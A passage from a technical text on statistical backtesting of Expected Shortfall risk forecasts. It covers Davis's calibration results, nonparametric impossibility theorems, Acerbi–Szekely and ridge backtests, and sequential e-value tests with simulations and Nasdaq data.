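The coin-toss result for VaR depends on exceedances having a fixed probability. Expected Shortfall is an average, and a correct forecast of an average does not determine how often the outcome will exceed it or by how much.

We can treat ES as an ordinary mean by rewriting the losses. If $q$ is the day's correct 95% VaR, replace the loss $Y$ by

$$Y' = q + \frac{(Y-q)^+}{0.05},$$

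where $(Y-q)^+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds $q$, or zero if it does not. The expected value of $Y'$ is the 95% ES. In the small distribution used earlier, with a VaR of 3 and an ES of 6.4, every loss up to 3 becomes 3, a loss of 4 becomes 23 and a loss of 10 becomes 143. Even a perfect ES forecaster is therefore too high on most days and far too low on a few, and her average error depends heavily on those few.

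### Davis's theorem for means

Davis concludes that the coin-toss argument does not appear to extend to means. For VaR, we compare $U_k = F_k(Y_k)$ with 0.95, which is the same number every day. If we apply $F_k$ to the loss and the mean $\mu_k$, we compare $U_k$ with $F_k(\mu_k)$, the position of the mean within that day's distribution. That position changes with the shape of the distribution. It is constant in some cases, such as symmetric distributions, where the mean is the median, but Davis does not consider symmetric distributions relevant to risk management.

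The quantile that ES corresponds to also depends on the shape of the tail. For normal losses, the 95% ES equals the 98.0% quantile, but if the tail beyond VaR follows a power law with index 3, it equals the 98.5% quantile. Checking an ES forecast by counting how often losses exceed it therefore requires knowing the shape of the tail, which is unknown.

Davis therefore works with the errors themselves. Let $X_k = Y_k - \mu_k$ be the error of a correct forecast, $S_n$ the sum of the first $n$ errors, and $\langle S\rangle_n$ the sum of their conditional variances, or the predicted variation. Each error is divided by one plus the predicted variation up to that day. Someone who knew the process would know this divisor the evening before, so the weighted errors still add up to a martingale. Their variances sum to at most 1, so the weighted total converges to a finite limit. Kronecker's lemma then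 implies that $S_n/\langle S\rangle_n$ tends to zero whenever the predicted variation grows without limit.

An assessor cannot use this ratio, because the conditional variances belong to the unknown process. Davis replaces them with the realised variation $Q_n$, the sum of squared errors. His Theorem 6.5 states that $S_n/Q_n$ tends to zero with probability one for every process that meets three conditions:

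- Every loss has a finite variance.
- The predicted variation grows without limit.
- In the long run, the realised variation stays above some fixed fraction of the predicted variation.

Davis's preprint contains two slips. First, it defines $Q_n$ as the sum of squared changes in $S_n$, which are the forecast errors, but then writes it as the sum of squared raw losses, $\sum Y_k^2$. The two agree only if every mean is zero. Davis's slides write the forecast error as a $Y$ with a mark above it, so he probably dropped the mark. Second, $Q_n$ includes the outcome of day $n$, but his definition of calibration requires the norming sequence to be known the evening before. Neither slip affects the limit, because the proof works for any $Q_n$ that satisfies the third condition. To fit the definition, one could divide by $Q_{n-1}$ and restate the third condition to match.

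Using forecast errors also has a drawback, because bad forecasts make $Q_n$ larger. Suppose losses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a forecaster overstates the mean by $k$ on day $k$. After 1,000 days her errors add up to about −500,000 and their squares to about 334 million, so the ratio is −0.0015. A perfect forecaster's ratio would typically be around 0.03 in size. Both ratios tend to zero, so the bad forecaster passes. She would fail if $Q_n$ used raw losses, so the misprinted formula is better in this one respect.

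### A loss that almost never comes

The third condition excludes cases like the following. Losses on different days are independent. On day $k$ the loss is $k^2$ with probability $1/(k^2+1)$, and otherwise it is −1, a gain of 1. The mean is

$$k^2\cdot\frac{1}{k^2+1} - 1\cdot\frac{k^2}{k^2+1} = 0,$$

so a forecaster who reports 0 is right every day. But the probabilities of a large loss, added up over all days to infinity, come to only about 1.08. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, large losses therefore occur only finitely often. After the last one every outcome is −1, and the average error of the correct forecast, measured as loss minus forecast, tends to −1. Someone who reported −1 every day would be wrong every day, yet her average error would tend to zero.

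The variance on day $k$ is $k^2$, which is finite, and the variances sum to infinity, so the first two conditions hold. After 1,000 days the predicted variation is about 334 million, but the realised variation is usually only a little over 1,000, because each ordinary day adds 1. The ratio of realised to predicted variation tends to zero, so the third condition fails. $S_n/Q_n$ then tends to −1 as well.

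An assessor cannot discover this from the record. A long run of gains of 1 looks the same whether the correct mean is −1 or 0, and she cannot check the third condition without the variances, which she does not know.

The example depends on the possible losses growing forever. If the losses were independent and had the same distribution, the average error of correct forecasts would converge to zero as long as the mean was finite. But the convergence could take arbitrarily long, because the average is unreliable until the record contains enough of the rare losses that contribute to the mean.

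### How much of ES lies beyond the data

Davis measures the problem with a power-law tail. Suppose that we can estimate quantiles up to level $\eta$, and that beyond the quantile $q_\eta$ the probability of a loss larger than $x$ is $(1-\eta)(x/q_\eta)^{-\kappa}$. The tail index $\kappa$ must be above 1 for the mean to be finite, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Davis's Proposition 7.2 then gives

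$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^\eta q_u\,du \;+\; \frac{1-\eta}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\kappa\,q_\eta}{\kappa-1}.$$

The integral uses quantiles that we can estimate, but the other term depends on $\kappa$ and grows without limit as $\kappa$ falls towards 1. From the largest 5% of weekly moves in the FTSE 100, Davis estimates an index of 2.35 for falls and 3.25 for rises.

Suppose a desk's 95% VaR is £1 million and its 99% VaR is £1.98 million, with the quantiles in between following a power law with index 2.35. Nothing is known beyond 99%. The 95% ES then depends on the tail index as follows, in millions of pounds:

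| Tail index beyond 99% | Contribution up to 99% | Contribution beyond 99% | 95% ES | Share from beyond 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.25 | 1.05 | 0.57 | 1.62 | 35% |
| 2.35 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 1.74 | 40% |
| 1.2 | 1.05 | 2.38 | 3.43 | 69% |

If each index applied from the 95% level upwards, the shares would be 33%, 40% and 76%. Either way, at least a third of the ES comes from the worst 1% of days, or two to three days a year.

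Davis concludes that any ES estimate depends on assumptions about the tail that no finite set of data can verify. This is right if the tail may have any shape. If the tail were a power law that never changed, its index $\kappa$ could be estimated from $m$ tail losses with a standard error of roughly $\kappa/\sqrt{m}$. For an index of 2.35, the standard error is 0.74 with ten losses and 0.07 with a thousand. But the data cannot show that the power law continues beyond the largest loss so far, or that tomorrow's tail resembles the tail of past returns.

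Davis illustrates the second danger with a simulation of 10,000 returns. The 99% VaR stays the same throughout, but the tail index beyond it switches at random between 2.2 and 3.0. Phases with index 2.2 last 33 periods on average and those with index 3.0 last 100, so the index is 3.0 about three quarters of the time. Davis estimates the index from every window of 5,000 returns and gets values between 2.53 and 3.44. He concludes that ES figures based on these estimates would always be wrong, and would be too low about a quarter of the time. The true share may be higher, because an estimated index above 3.0 makes ES too low in both phases.

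The errors are moderate. The 99% ES is $\kappa/(\kappa-1)$ times the 99% VaR, so the estimates put it between 1.41 and 1.65 times VaR. The true multiple is 1.83 in the heavy-tailed phase and 1.5 in the other. The estimated ES is therefore 10% to 23% too low when the tail is heavy, and between 6% too low and 10% too high when it is not. A 99% VaR backtest would not detect these errors, because the VaR never changes.

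### Six ways round the problem

Davis lists six ways to produce an ES figure, or something like it, despite the missing tail. Four extend the tail by assumption. For example, a forecaster can use the estimated tail index beyond the last reliable quantile, although tomorrow's conditional distribution may not have the same tail as a pool of past returns. She can adopt an econometric model and accept the tail it implies, but modellers usually choose that tail by looking at the same pooled returns. Extreme-value theory gives a mathematical reason for power-law tails, but it describes independent draws from one distribution, and Davis thinks it better suited to the very high levels used for capital.

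She can also work out the index from two known quantiles. In the example above, the 95% and 99% VaRs imply an index of 2.35. An estimate of the 99% VaR that was 10% too high would give 2.06, and one that was 10% too low would give 2.78. Davis expects such estimates to be very noisy.

The other two proposals leave out the extreme tail. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo would average the quantiles only up to some level below 100%. Kou and colleagues would replace the mean loss beyond VaR with the median loss, called the conditional median shortfall. Half of the losses beyond the 95% VaR are larger than the 97.5% VaR, so the median shortfall at 95% is the 97.5% VaR. In the example, the average of the quantiles from 95% to 99% is £1.31 million and the median shortfall is £1.34 million, whichever tail index applies.

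Davis prefers median shortfall because it is easy to compute, has a clear meaning and satisfies the axioms Kou and colleagues propose. Everything he proves for VaR, including the exact binomial test, also applies to median shortfall. But median shortfall does not depend on the size of the worst losses. In the small discrete distribution, raising the worst loss from 10 to 40 nearly triples the 95% ES but leaves the median shortfall at 4. Replacing ES with median shortfall therefore makes the forecast checkable by giving up most of what ES was meant to add to VaR.

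### The limits of testing a mean

The difficulty remains even when the distribution stays the same from day to day. *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) contains a theorem about independent draws from a single distribution, which is a much easier setting than Davis's. Suppose we want to test whether the mean is zero, and we assume only that the distribution has a finite mean. By the theorem, any test that rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time also rejects a false one at most 5% of the time, so we could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time.

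The proof starts with any distribution $P$ whose mean is not zero. It then constructs a mixture that draws from $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise from a distribution extreme enough to make the overall mean zero. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, a sample of size $n$ from the mixture contains no extreme draw and looks exactly like a sample from $P$. This probability can be made as close to 1 as we like by choosing a small enough $\varepsilon$. The test must therefore reject the mixture almost as often as it rejects $P$, even though the hypothesis is true for the mixture.

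The result for confidence intervals is just as severe. If a method always gives a bounded interval for even one of the distributions we allow, it can't guarantee coverage above zero across all of them. Romano and Wolf (2000) explain in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency* that this holds even if we allow only distributions whose moments are all finite.

The amount by which a loss exceeds VaR cannot be negative, so a rare event can raise the mean excess enormously but can hardly lower it. Very large losses can therefore be strong evidence that an ES forecast is too low, and e-value tests use this. But a record without such losses can never establish that the forecast is high enough. For example, if a desk with a 95% VaR of £1 million loses £125 million more than that once in ten years on average, this possibility alone adds about £1 million to its 95% ES. Yet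 there is a 90% chance that a given year passes without such a loss.

Useful inference is possible again when the losses have known limits. Romano and Wolf assume that every outcome lies between 0 and 1 and construct an interval that contains the true mean with at least the stated probability at every sample size. In large samples it is about as short as the usual interval based on the normal distribution. The usual interval and the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data, have no such guarantee even for bounded outcomes. If the outcome is 1 with probability one in a thousand and otherwise 0, a sample of 250 consists entirely of zeros 78% of the time. Both methods then give an interval containing only 0, which excludes the true mean of 0.001.

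A portfolio of shares held without borrowing cannot lose more than its value, but this bound is usually far above the losses that matter. An older method that Romano and Wolf improve on gives a 95% interval that extends up to $1.36/\sqrt{n}$ times the possible range on either side of the average. With $n = 250$ days and a range of £100 million, that is up to £8.6 million on either side. A desk that sells options may have no bound on its losses.

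### Tests for a fixed number of days

Any practical test of ES therefore needs some assumption about the tail. Bayer and Dimitriadis (2018) note that most proposed tests of ES are indirect because ES has no counterpart to the series of exceedances that most VaR backtests rely on.

McNeil and Rüdiger Frey published an early test of ES forecasts in 2000. On each day with an exceedance, they subtract the ES forecast from the loss and divide by the forecast volatility. If the forecasts are right, and the volatility of losses changes but the shape of their distribution does not, these residuals are independent draws from one distribution with mean zero. McNeil and Frey use the bootstrap to test whether their average is significantly above zero. In a working version of the paper, they applied the test to the S&P 500, the DAX, BMW shares, the dollar–sterling rate and gold. Models with normal shocks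 failed every time, with p-values well below 0.01. Models with a fitted heavy tail passed in 11 of 15 cases at the 5% level.

The series contained thousands of days, which gave enough residuals to show that the normal model was wrong. A single year has only six or seven exceedances of a 97.5% VaR. Resampling six residuals cannot produce one larger than the largest of the six, so the bootstrap has the weakness that Romano and Wolf describe. Assuming a constant shape also rules out a tail index that switches, as it does in Davis's simulation.

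Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, propose three tests that allow the shape to change. With losses as positive numbers, the first two statistics are

$$Z_1 = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum \frac{Y_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}, \qquad Z_2 = 1 - \frac{1}{T(1-\beta)}\sum \frac{Y_t}{\mathrm{ES}_t}.$$

Both sums run over the days with exceedances. $N$ is the number of those days and $T$ is the total number of days. If the forecasts are right, both statistics have expected value zero (for $Z_1$, given at least one exceedance). Negative values suggest that the forecasts understate risk. $Z_1$ measures only the average size of the exceedances, so it needs a separate VaR test. $Z_2$ combines their size with their number. Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% ES of £2 million on each of 250 days and has ten exceedances with an average loss of £2.2 million. $Z_1$ is then −0.10. The expected number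 of exceedances is 6.25, so $Z_2$ is 1 − 10 × 1.1 / 6.25 = −0.76.

The third statistic, $Z_3$, uses the position of each loss in the distribution predicted for its day. For each day, Acerbi and Szekely convert all 250 positions into losses using that day's predicted distribution, and estimate ES from the largest of these losses. They compare each day's estimate with the average estimate a correct model would produce, then average the comparisons over all days.

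To find a p-value, they simulate thousands of artificial records from the bank's own predicted distributions and count how often the statistic is lower than the one observed. They describe the tests as free of distributional assumptions other than continuity, although they also treat the days as independent. The method needs no outside model, but the p-value is right only if the bank's whole predicted tail is right, because correct ES and VaR forecasts give $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ the right mean but not a known spread. The pass mark therefore depends on the model being tested, unlike the pass mark for a VaR count, which is the same for every bank. This dependence conflicts with the strong prequential principle.

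For $Z_2$ the dependence is often slight. Acerbi and Szekely find that the 5% threshold is −0.70 for normal losses and −0.82 for a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail index is 3. They therefore suggest a fixed threshold of −0.7, and a stricter one of −1.8 for a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The bank in the example would fail the first. With fixed thresholds, a supervisor would need only two numbers a day, the ES forecast and the size of any exceedance. The stricter threshold is less stable and should be −4.4 at three degrees of freedom. Davis's tail index estimate of 2.35 for falls in the FTSE 100 suggests an even heavier tail, although pooled returns usually have heavier tails than any one day's distribution because volatility changes.

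Acerbi and Szekely also simulate how often each test catches a faulty model in 250 days, compared with a count of 99% VaR exceedances. These are some of their results for a false alarm rate of about 4%:

| Fault in the forecast | $Z_1$ | $Z_2$ | $Z_3$ | VaR count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True losses are 22% larger throughout | – | 52% | 25% | 37% |
| True tail is heavier, variance correct | – | 9% | 31% | 7% |
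| True tail is heavier, 97.5% VaR correct | 73% | 29% | 63% | 25% |

In the last two rows, the forecast has ten degrees of freedom and the true distribution has three. $Z_2$ is best when the forecaster misjudges volatility, but $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ are better when she misjudges the tail. In the middle row, the ES forecast is about 13% too low, and $Z_2$ fails to detect this in nine years out of ten. Davis worries most about faults of this kind.

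### When the VaR forecast is wrong

An ES test uses the VaR forecast to determine which losses belong to the tail, so an error in VaR can look like an error in ES or hide one. *General properties of backtestable statistics* (Acerbi and Szekely, 2017) defines a risk measure as backtestable if some function of only the forecast and the outcome has an expected value that is zero exactly when the forecast is right and that strictly increases with the forecast. A function that meets the first condition is called an identification function. The second condition ensures that, of two forecasts that are too low, the lower one gets the worse result. The mean is backtestable, and so is VaR for suitable distributions. ES is not, because any such function for ES also needs VaR. The variance is not backtestable either, because its function needs the mean, yet statisticians have always tested variance forecasts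 without much trouble.

Acerbi and Szekely explain this by a property that the variance and ES share. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved in 2000 that the expected value of

$$v + \frac{(Y-v)^+}{1-\beta}$$

is smallest when $v$ is the true VaR, and that the smallest value is ES. This is the rewritten loss $Y'$ from the start of the section, with the forecast $v$ in place of the true VaR. Acerbi and Szekely test ES by subtracting this quantity from the ES forecast and averaging over days. They call it a "ridge" backtest, because a walker who strays to either side of a ridge always ends up lower. If $v$ is wrong in either direction, the ES forecast looks too low, never too high. Near the true VaR the curve is almost flat, so small errors hardly matter.

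For standard normal losses, the ridge backtest and $Z_2$ respond differently to an error in the reported VaR. The true 95% VaR is 1.645 and the ES is 2.063. If a bank reports the correct ES but a VaR of 1.5, the ridge backtest makes ES look about 1% too low on average, while the expected value of $Z_2$ falls to −0.26 because ordinary losses now count as exceedances. If the bank reports a VaR of 1.8 instead, the ridge result is about the same, but the expected value of $Z_2$ rises to +0.23. The bank could exploit this by reporting a VaR of 1.8 and an ES of 1.81. Its ES would be 12% too low, yet $Z_2$ would still average +0.13. The ridge backtest would average −0.28 and reveal the understatement in a long enough record.

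Acerbi and Szekely recommend the ridge backtest over $Z_2$ in all circumstances. In a companion article, *The minimally biased backtest for ES*, they state that some sensitivity to VaR errors is unavoidable in any ES backtest and that theirs minimises it. The ridge backtest's bias is cautious only for a supervisor looking for understated risk, and it works against anyone trying to show that a bank's ES is too high.

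The ridge backtest also has an advantage over counting exceedances, because its expected result is the error in the ES forecast, in pounds, if the VaR forecast is right. Acerbi and Szekely call such a backtest sharp. An exceedance rate shows whether VaR is too low but not by how much, because the gap also depends on the distribution of losses between the forecast and the true quantile. But a year's average measures the ES error less precisely when the tail is heavier. Over 250 independent days, its standard error is about 8% of ES for normal losses, about 33% for a power-law tail with index 2.35 beyond VaR, and infinite for an index of 2 or less.

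## Sequential tests for underestimated Expected Shortfall

A supervisor sees a new loss every day and wants to step in as soon as a bank's ES forecasts look too low. The tests described so far do not allow this, because each is valid only for a number of days fixed in advance. If the supervisor repeats such a test every day until it rejects, chance alone eventually produces a rejection. *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2025) simulates this with correct forecasts and a conventional test at the 5% level. The repeated test rejects 2% of the simulated records within 1,000 days, 15% within 10,000 and 90% within 100,000. The paper proposes measuring the evidence by a gambler's wealth instead.

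### Wealth as evidence

The gambler in the rain example bought one ticket a day, whatever had happened before. Suppose instead that she starts with £1, never borrows, and stakes a fraction of her current wealth each day. Every £1 staked pays back £$E$, where $E$ is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the forecast is adequate. A payoff with these two properties is called an e-value. If she stakes the fraction $\lambda_t$ on day $t$ and keeps the rest, her wealth becomes

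$$M_t = M_{t-1}\,(1-\lambda_t+\lambda_t E_t).$$

She has to choose $\lambda_t$ before she sees the loss. If the forecasts are adequate, the factor in brackets has an expected value of at most 1 for any choice of $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1, so she cannot expect her wealth to grow. Her wealth is then a supermartingale, a process whose expected next change is zero or negative.

Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often such a gambler can get rich by luck:

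$$\mathbb{P}\big(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t\big) \le \alpha.$$

To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has £20. Her expected wealth when she stops is still at most £1. Her wealth is never negative, so if she had more than a 5% chance of reaching £20, those cases alone would push the expectation above £1. A supervisor who raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how long the record is or how often she checks it.

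### An e-value for Expected Shortfall

If both forecasts are right, the expected excess of the loss over VaR is $(1-\beta)(\mathrm{ES}-\mathrm{VaR})$. Wang and colleagues divide the actual excess by the figure that the forecasts imply. With a VaR forecast $z$, an ES forecast $r$ and a loss $Y$, the e-value is

$$e(Y,r,z)=\frac{(Y-z)^+}{(1-\beta)(r-z)}.$$

Suppose a bank forecasts a 97.5% VaR of £2 million and an ES of £2.5 million. The e-value's denominator, in millions of pounds, is 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125. A loss of £3 million exceeds VaR by £1 million, so the e-value is 1 / 0.0125 = 80, and a gambler who stakes 2% of her wealth multiplies it by 0.98 + 0.02 × 80 = 2.58. On a day without an exceedance, the e-value is 0 and her wealth is multiplied by 0.98. It takes 47 such days to cancel the gain from that loss.

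If the forecasts are right and the loss distribution is continuous, an exceedance occurs once in 40 days on average, and the average excess is £0.5 million. An exceedance of that size multiplies her wealth by 1.78, but after 39 days without one as well, she has 81% of her starting wealth. If the true ES is £3 million, the average excess is £1 million, and she ends the 40 days with 117% of her starting wealth. At that rate, her wealth would grow from 1 to 10 in about 576 days.

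The hypothesis under test is that on every day, given everything known the evening before,

$$z_t = \mathrm{VaR}_\beta \quad\text{and}\quad r_t \ge \mathrm{ES}_\beta.$$

Beyond this, the losses need only have a finite mean. They may depend on one another in any way, their variance may be infinite, and their distribution may have gaps or jumps and a tail that changes shape every day. Ville's inequality uses only the mean of the e-value, so this test, unlike Acerbi and Szekely's, needs no model of the tail. The alarm threshold is therefore the same for every bank and every process, much as the strong prequential principle requires. The actual false alarm rate varies with the process but never exceeds the limit.

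If the ES forecast is too low, the expected e-value is above 1 for any VaR forecast below the ES forecast, because a wrong VaR can only make ES look more understated, as in the ridge backtest. A bank therefore cannot make a low ES forecast look adequate on average by misreporting VaR. Wang and colleagues also prove that essentially no e-value is better. Any e-value that increases with the loss and responds to underestimated ES in the required way is at most a mixture of theirs and the constant 1, which amounts to staking less.

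### Errors in the VaR forecast

A drawback of this property is that a wrong VaR forecast raises the expected e-value above 1 even when the ES forecast is right. In the earlier example with standard normal losses, a bank that reports the correct 95% ES has an expected e-value of 1.04 if it reports a VaR of 1.5, and 1.09 if it reports 1.8. Errors of this size would take a long time to produce an alarm, but larger ones would not. If the true VaR is 2, the true ES is 2.5, and excesses over VaR follow an exponential distribution, a bank that reports the correct ES with a VaR of 2.4 has an expected e-value of about 2.2.

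That bank's forecasts were inadequate even though it reported ES correctly. By overstating VaR, it narrowed the gap between the two figures and so implied that losses beyond VaR are much smaller than they really are. An alarm is therefore evidence against the pair of forecasts, not necessarily against ES. Wang and colleagues show that a bank can safely overstate both figures if the gap between them is at least as large as the true gap. Raising both by 10% or by £1 million meets this condition when VaR is positive.

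### Why overestimation goes undetected

The e-value is closely related to the ridge backtest. Let $D$ be the ES forecast minus the ridge quantity $z+(Y-z)^+/(1-\beta)$. Then

$$e = 1-\frac{D}{r-z}.$$

On a quiet day $D$ equals $r-z$, its largest possible value, but it has no lower limit. A gambler who bets that ES is too low therefore never loses more than her stake. To bet that ES is too high, she would have to take the other side. In the example above, she would gain 2% on each quiet day and lose 158% of her wealth on a loss of £3 million. Her wealth would then be negative, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. A smaller stake would keep her wealth positive after that loss, but losses have no upper limit, so a larger one could still make it negative.

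Wang and colleagues write that testing for overestimation "seems to be very challenging" and that their method does not apply to it. Bahadur and Savage's argument about rare, extreme outcomes suggests that no other payoff would help unless we restrict the tail. VaR does not have this problem, because a bet on an exceedance has a bounded payoff in both directions. Wang and colleagues suggest testing both sides by averaging two wealth processes.

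A bank can therefore always pass by being cautious enough. If it reports an ES of £42 million with a VaR of £2 million, a loss of £3 million has an e-value of 1 and leaves the gambler's wealth unchanged. Wang and colleagues accept this because a bank that reports a higher ES normally holds more capital, and a supervisor does not mind that. Passing is much less informative for a risk manager who wants the forecast to distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

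### How much to bet

Any rule for choosing $\lambda_t$ keeps the false alarm guarantee, but a poor rule can miss bad forecasts. For the bank whose true ES is £3 million, if every exceedance is £1 million above VaR, the best constant stake is 1.27%, which multiplies wealth by ten in about 469 days. With a stake of 5%, wealth shrinks by a third every 40 days even though the forecasts are wrong, because the losses on days without an exceedance outweigh the gains on days with one.

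The best stake maximizes the expected logarithm of the day's growth factor, a rule that John Kelly proposed in 1956. It depends on the true loss distribution, which the supervisor does not know. Wang and colleagues estimate it from the past in two ways. One uses the e-values observed so far, and a simple approximation to the resulting stake is

$$\lambda_t \approx \frac{\sum_{s<t}(e_s-1)}{\sum_{s<t}(e_s-1)^2},$$

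with negative values replaced by 0 and large ones capped at one half. The other recalculates the e-values of all past losses using today's forecasts. The e-value rule works better when losses and forecasts grow together, as they do when a bank expands. The loss rule works better when the loss distribution is stable but the forecasts jump about, because it raises the stake on days when the forecast is unusually low. Wang and colleagues recommend dividing the initial £1 equally between the two rules.

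Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, simulate standard normal losses and a forecaster who picks her 99% VaR and ES at random from a few values, some too low and most too high. Wealth reaches 9 within 1,000 days in 2% of the runs with the e-value rule, 18% with the loss rule and 10% with the mixture. In another simulation, the volatility of losses rises and falls in a 500-day cycle while the forecaster assumes it is constant. The share of runs in which wealth reaches 9 is 10% when the gambler learns from the whole past and 38% when she uses only the last 50 days, because she then stops betting in calm periods and starts again when the forecasts are too low.

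A short memory also helps against a bank that tries to game the test by first overstating its risk, so that the gambler loses most of her wealth, and then understating it. But the formula above sets the stake to zero when past e-values average less than 1, so the gambler keeps most of her wealth through the cautious period. Wang and colleagues simulate a bank that makes 1,000 cautious forecasts followed by 1,000 forecasts that are much too low. With a 500-day memory, wealth reaches 10 in 99.9% of the runs, on average 488 days after the switch. In a similar simulation without the cautious period, reaching 10 took about 247 days on average, although that figure covers only alarms within 500 days. The supervisor can also choose the stake after seeing the day's forecast, so the bank cannot know the stake when it reports.

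### What the test detects in two years

Wang and colleagues simulate losses with changing volatility and skewed, heavy-tailed shocks. The forecasters use the right kind of volatility model, but some assume the wrong distribution for the shocks. The table shows how often wealth reaches each threshold within 500 days for 97.5% forecasts and the mixture of the two betting rules.

| Forecasts | Average ES forecast | Reaches 2 | Reaches 5 | Reaches 10 |
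|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal shocks | 0.91 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.3% |
| Student $t$ shocks | 1.07 | 88.1% | 63.9% | 43.1% |
| Skewed $t$ shocks (the right family) | 1.36 | 18.8% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| True process | 1.34 | 11.9% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| True process, ES lowered by 10% | 1.21 | 35.5% | 9.2% | 3.6% |

The test usually detects the normal model, whose ES is about a third too low, but it rarely detects a forecaster who reports 10% less than the true ES. False alarm rates are far below the guaranteed limits of 50%, 20% and 10%, but in simulations of correct VaR forecasts lasting 100,000 days, they rise to 39%, 14% and 7%.

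A sequential test can raise an alarm sooner if it assumes more about the losses. Yannick Hoga and Matei Demetrescu published a test in 2023 that relies on a parametric model of the losses. In simulations where volatility suddenly rises, Wang and colleagues find that this test raises an alarm more often than their own and up to about 30 days sooner.

### The Nasdaq from 2005 to 2021

Wang and colleagues also test 97.5% forecasts for the Nasdaq Composite share index from January 2005 to December 2021. Every day they refit a volatility model to the last 500 returns and combine it with each of three shock distributions to get three forecasts. A fourth forecast uses only the losses of the last 500 days, and a fifth adds 10% to the skewed $t$ forecast of ES. The table gives the number of trading days until wealth reached each threshold under the mixture of betting rules.

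| Forecasts | Average ES forecast | Days to 2 | Days to 5 | Days to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.68% | 540 | 610 | 713 |
| Student $t$ | 3.00% | 540 | 933 | 1,381 |
| Skewed $t$ | 3.20% | 540 | 2,639 | 2,889 |
| Skewed $t$, ES raised by 10% | 3.52% | never | never | never |
| Last 500 days | 3.66% | 756 | 862 | 931 |

Day 540 falls in late February 2007 and day 931 in September 2008. The forecaster who used the last 500 days had the highest average ES, yet the gambler's wealth reached 10 against her much sooner than against the skewed $t$ model. Her forecasts probably rose too slowly when the crisis began and stayed high long after it had passed. Her high average did not protect her, because the gambler profits on the days when the forecast is too low.

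In her case, wealth reached 10 on day 876 with the e-value betting rule but never with the loss rule, which estimates the stake from much the same past losses she used for her forecasts.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues repeat a conventional test of VaR and ES every day on the same data. At the 5% level, it rejects every model they test, including the one with ES raised by 10%, which it rejects on day 2,677. The Nasdaq's true ES is unknown, so this rejection might be justified, but the repeated test doesn't guarantee it.

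The results for a portfolio of 22 large American shares are similar. Wealth reaches 10 on day 714 against the normal model, on day 2,502 against the Student $t$ model and on day 2,972 against the skewed $t$ model. It never reaches 2 when the skewed $t$ forecast of ES is 10% higher.

### Testing without a VaR forecast

The test needs a VaR forecast at the same level as the ES forecast, and an error in the VaR forecast can cause an alarm. Bayer and Dimitriadis, who propose their own test in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, argue that supervisors lack the extra information most ES tests need, because banks do not have to report it. But Wang and colleagues prove that no e-value based only on the loss and the ES forecast can detect every underestimate without further assumptions. With only the ES forecast, a supervisor could bet that losses will exceed it too often, since a correct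 ES is at least as high as VaR. That bet misses a bank whose exceedances are much larger than they should be but not more frequent.

Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, avoid this problem by imagining many gamblers, each of whom assumes a different VaR. They raise the alarm only when the poorest gambler's wealth reaches the threshold. If one gambler assumes the true VaR, Ville's inequality limits the probability that her wealth ever triggers a false alarm. The poorest gambler never has more than she does, so the same limit applies to the test.

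To handle changing volatility, each gambler also assumes particular parameters for a standard model in which today's mean and volatility depend on past losses. The guarantee requires that one of these parameter settings, combined with a fixed multiple of volatility, gives the true VaR every day, and that the ES forecast lies above the true VaR by a small margin. The shape of the tail beyond VaR may still change. A computer can check only a finite grid of gamblers, so the guarantee strictly holds only in the limit of ever finer grids. In Wang and Yu's checks, refining the grid lowered the alarm rate by at most one percentage point.

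Wang and Yu credit the idea to an appendix of a paper by Casgrain, Larsson and Ziegel (2022), *Anytime-valid sequential testing for elicitable functionals via supermartingales*. That paper constructs wealth processes for a broad group of risk measures, including VaR and ES as a pair. As Wang and Yu summarize it, the test concerns values of VaR and ES that do not change from day to day, and it requires either a bounded identification function or a limit on how heavy that function's tails can be. E-backtesting avoids the tail restriction by betting in only one direction.

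To measure how much power the test loses when VaR is unknown, Wang and Yu simulate 500 days on which the ES forecast is about 10% too low and apply the same stakes in each version of the test. With normal shocks, wealth reaches 10 in 54% of the runs if the gambler knows the true VaR and the model parameters. This falls to 35% if she knows only the parameters and to 28% if she knows neither. With heavy-tailed shocks (a Student $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom), the figures are 11%, 9% and 6%. Heavy tails therefore reduce the test's power more than not knowing VaR does.

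In the same simulations, the original test with correct VaR forecasts and its own betting rules reaches 10 in 26% and 3% of the runs, slightly less often than the test without VaR. This may be because the test without VaR had 200 days of earlier data for setting its stakes, while the original test had none.

On the Nasdaq data, the test without VaR is faster. Wealth reaches 10 on day 363 against both the normal and the Student $t$ forecasts, and on day 541 against the skewed $t$. It reaches 2, but not 5, against the forecast with ES raised by 10%. These alarms are evidence that the ES forecasts are too low only if the assumed volatility model gives the true VaR for all seventeen years, which is a strong assumption.

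Wang and Yu also rerun the original test and get different dates from those in the table above. For the Student $t$ forecasts, wealth reaches 10 on day 541 instead of day 1,381. The exact dates evidently depend on details of the implementation. In both studies, wealth reaches 10 against all four ordinary forecasts and never reaches 2 against the raised one.

### Thresholds and sample sizes

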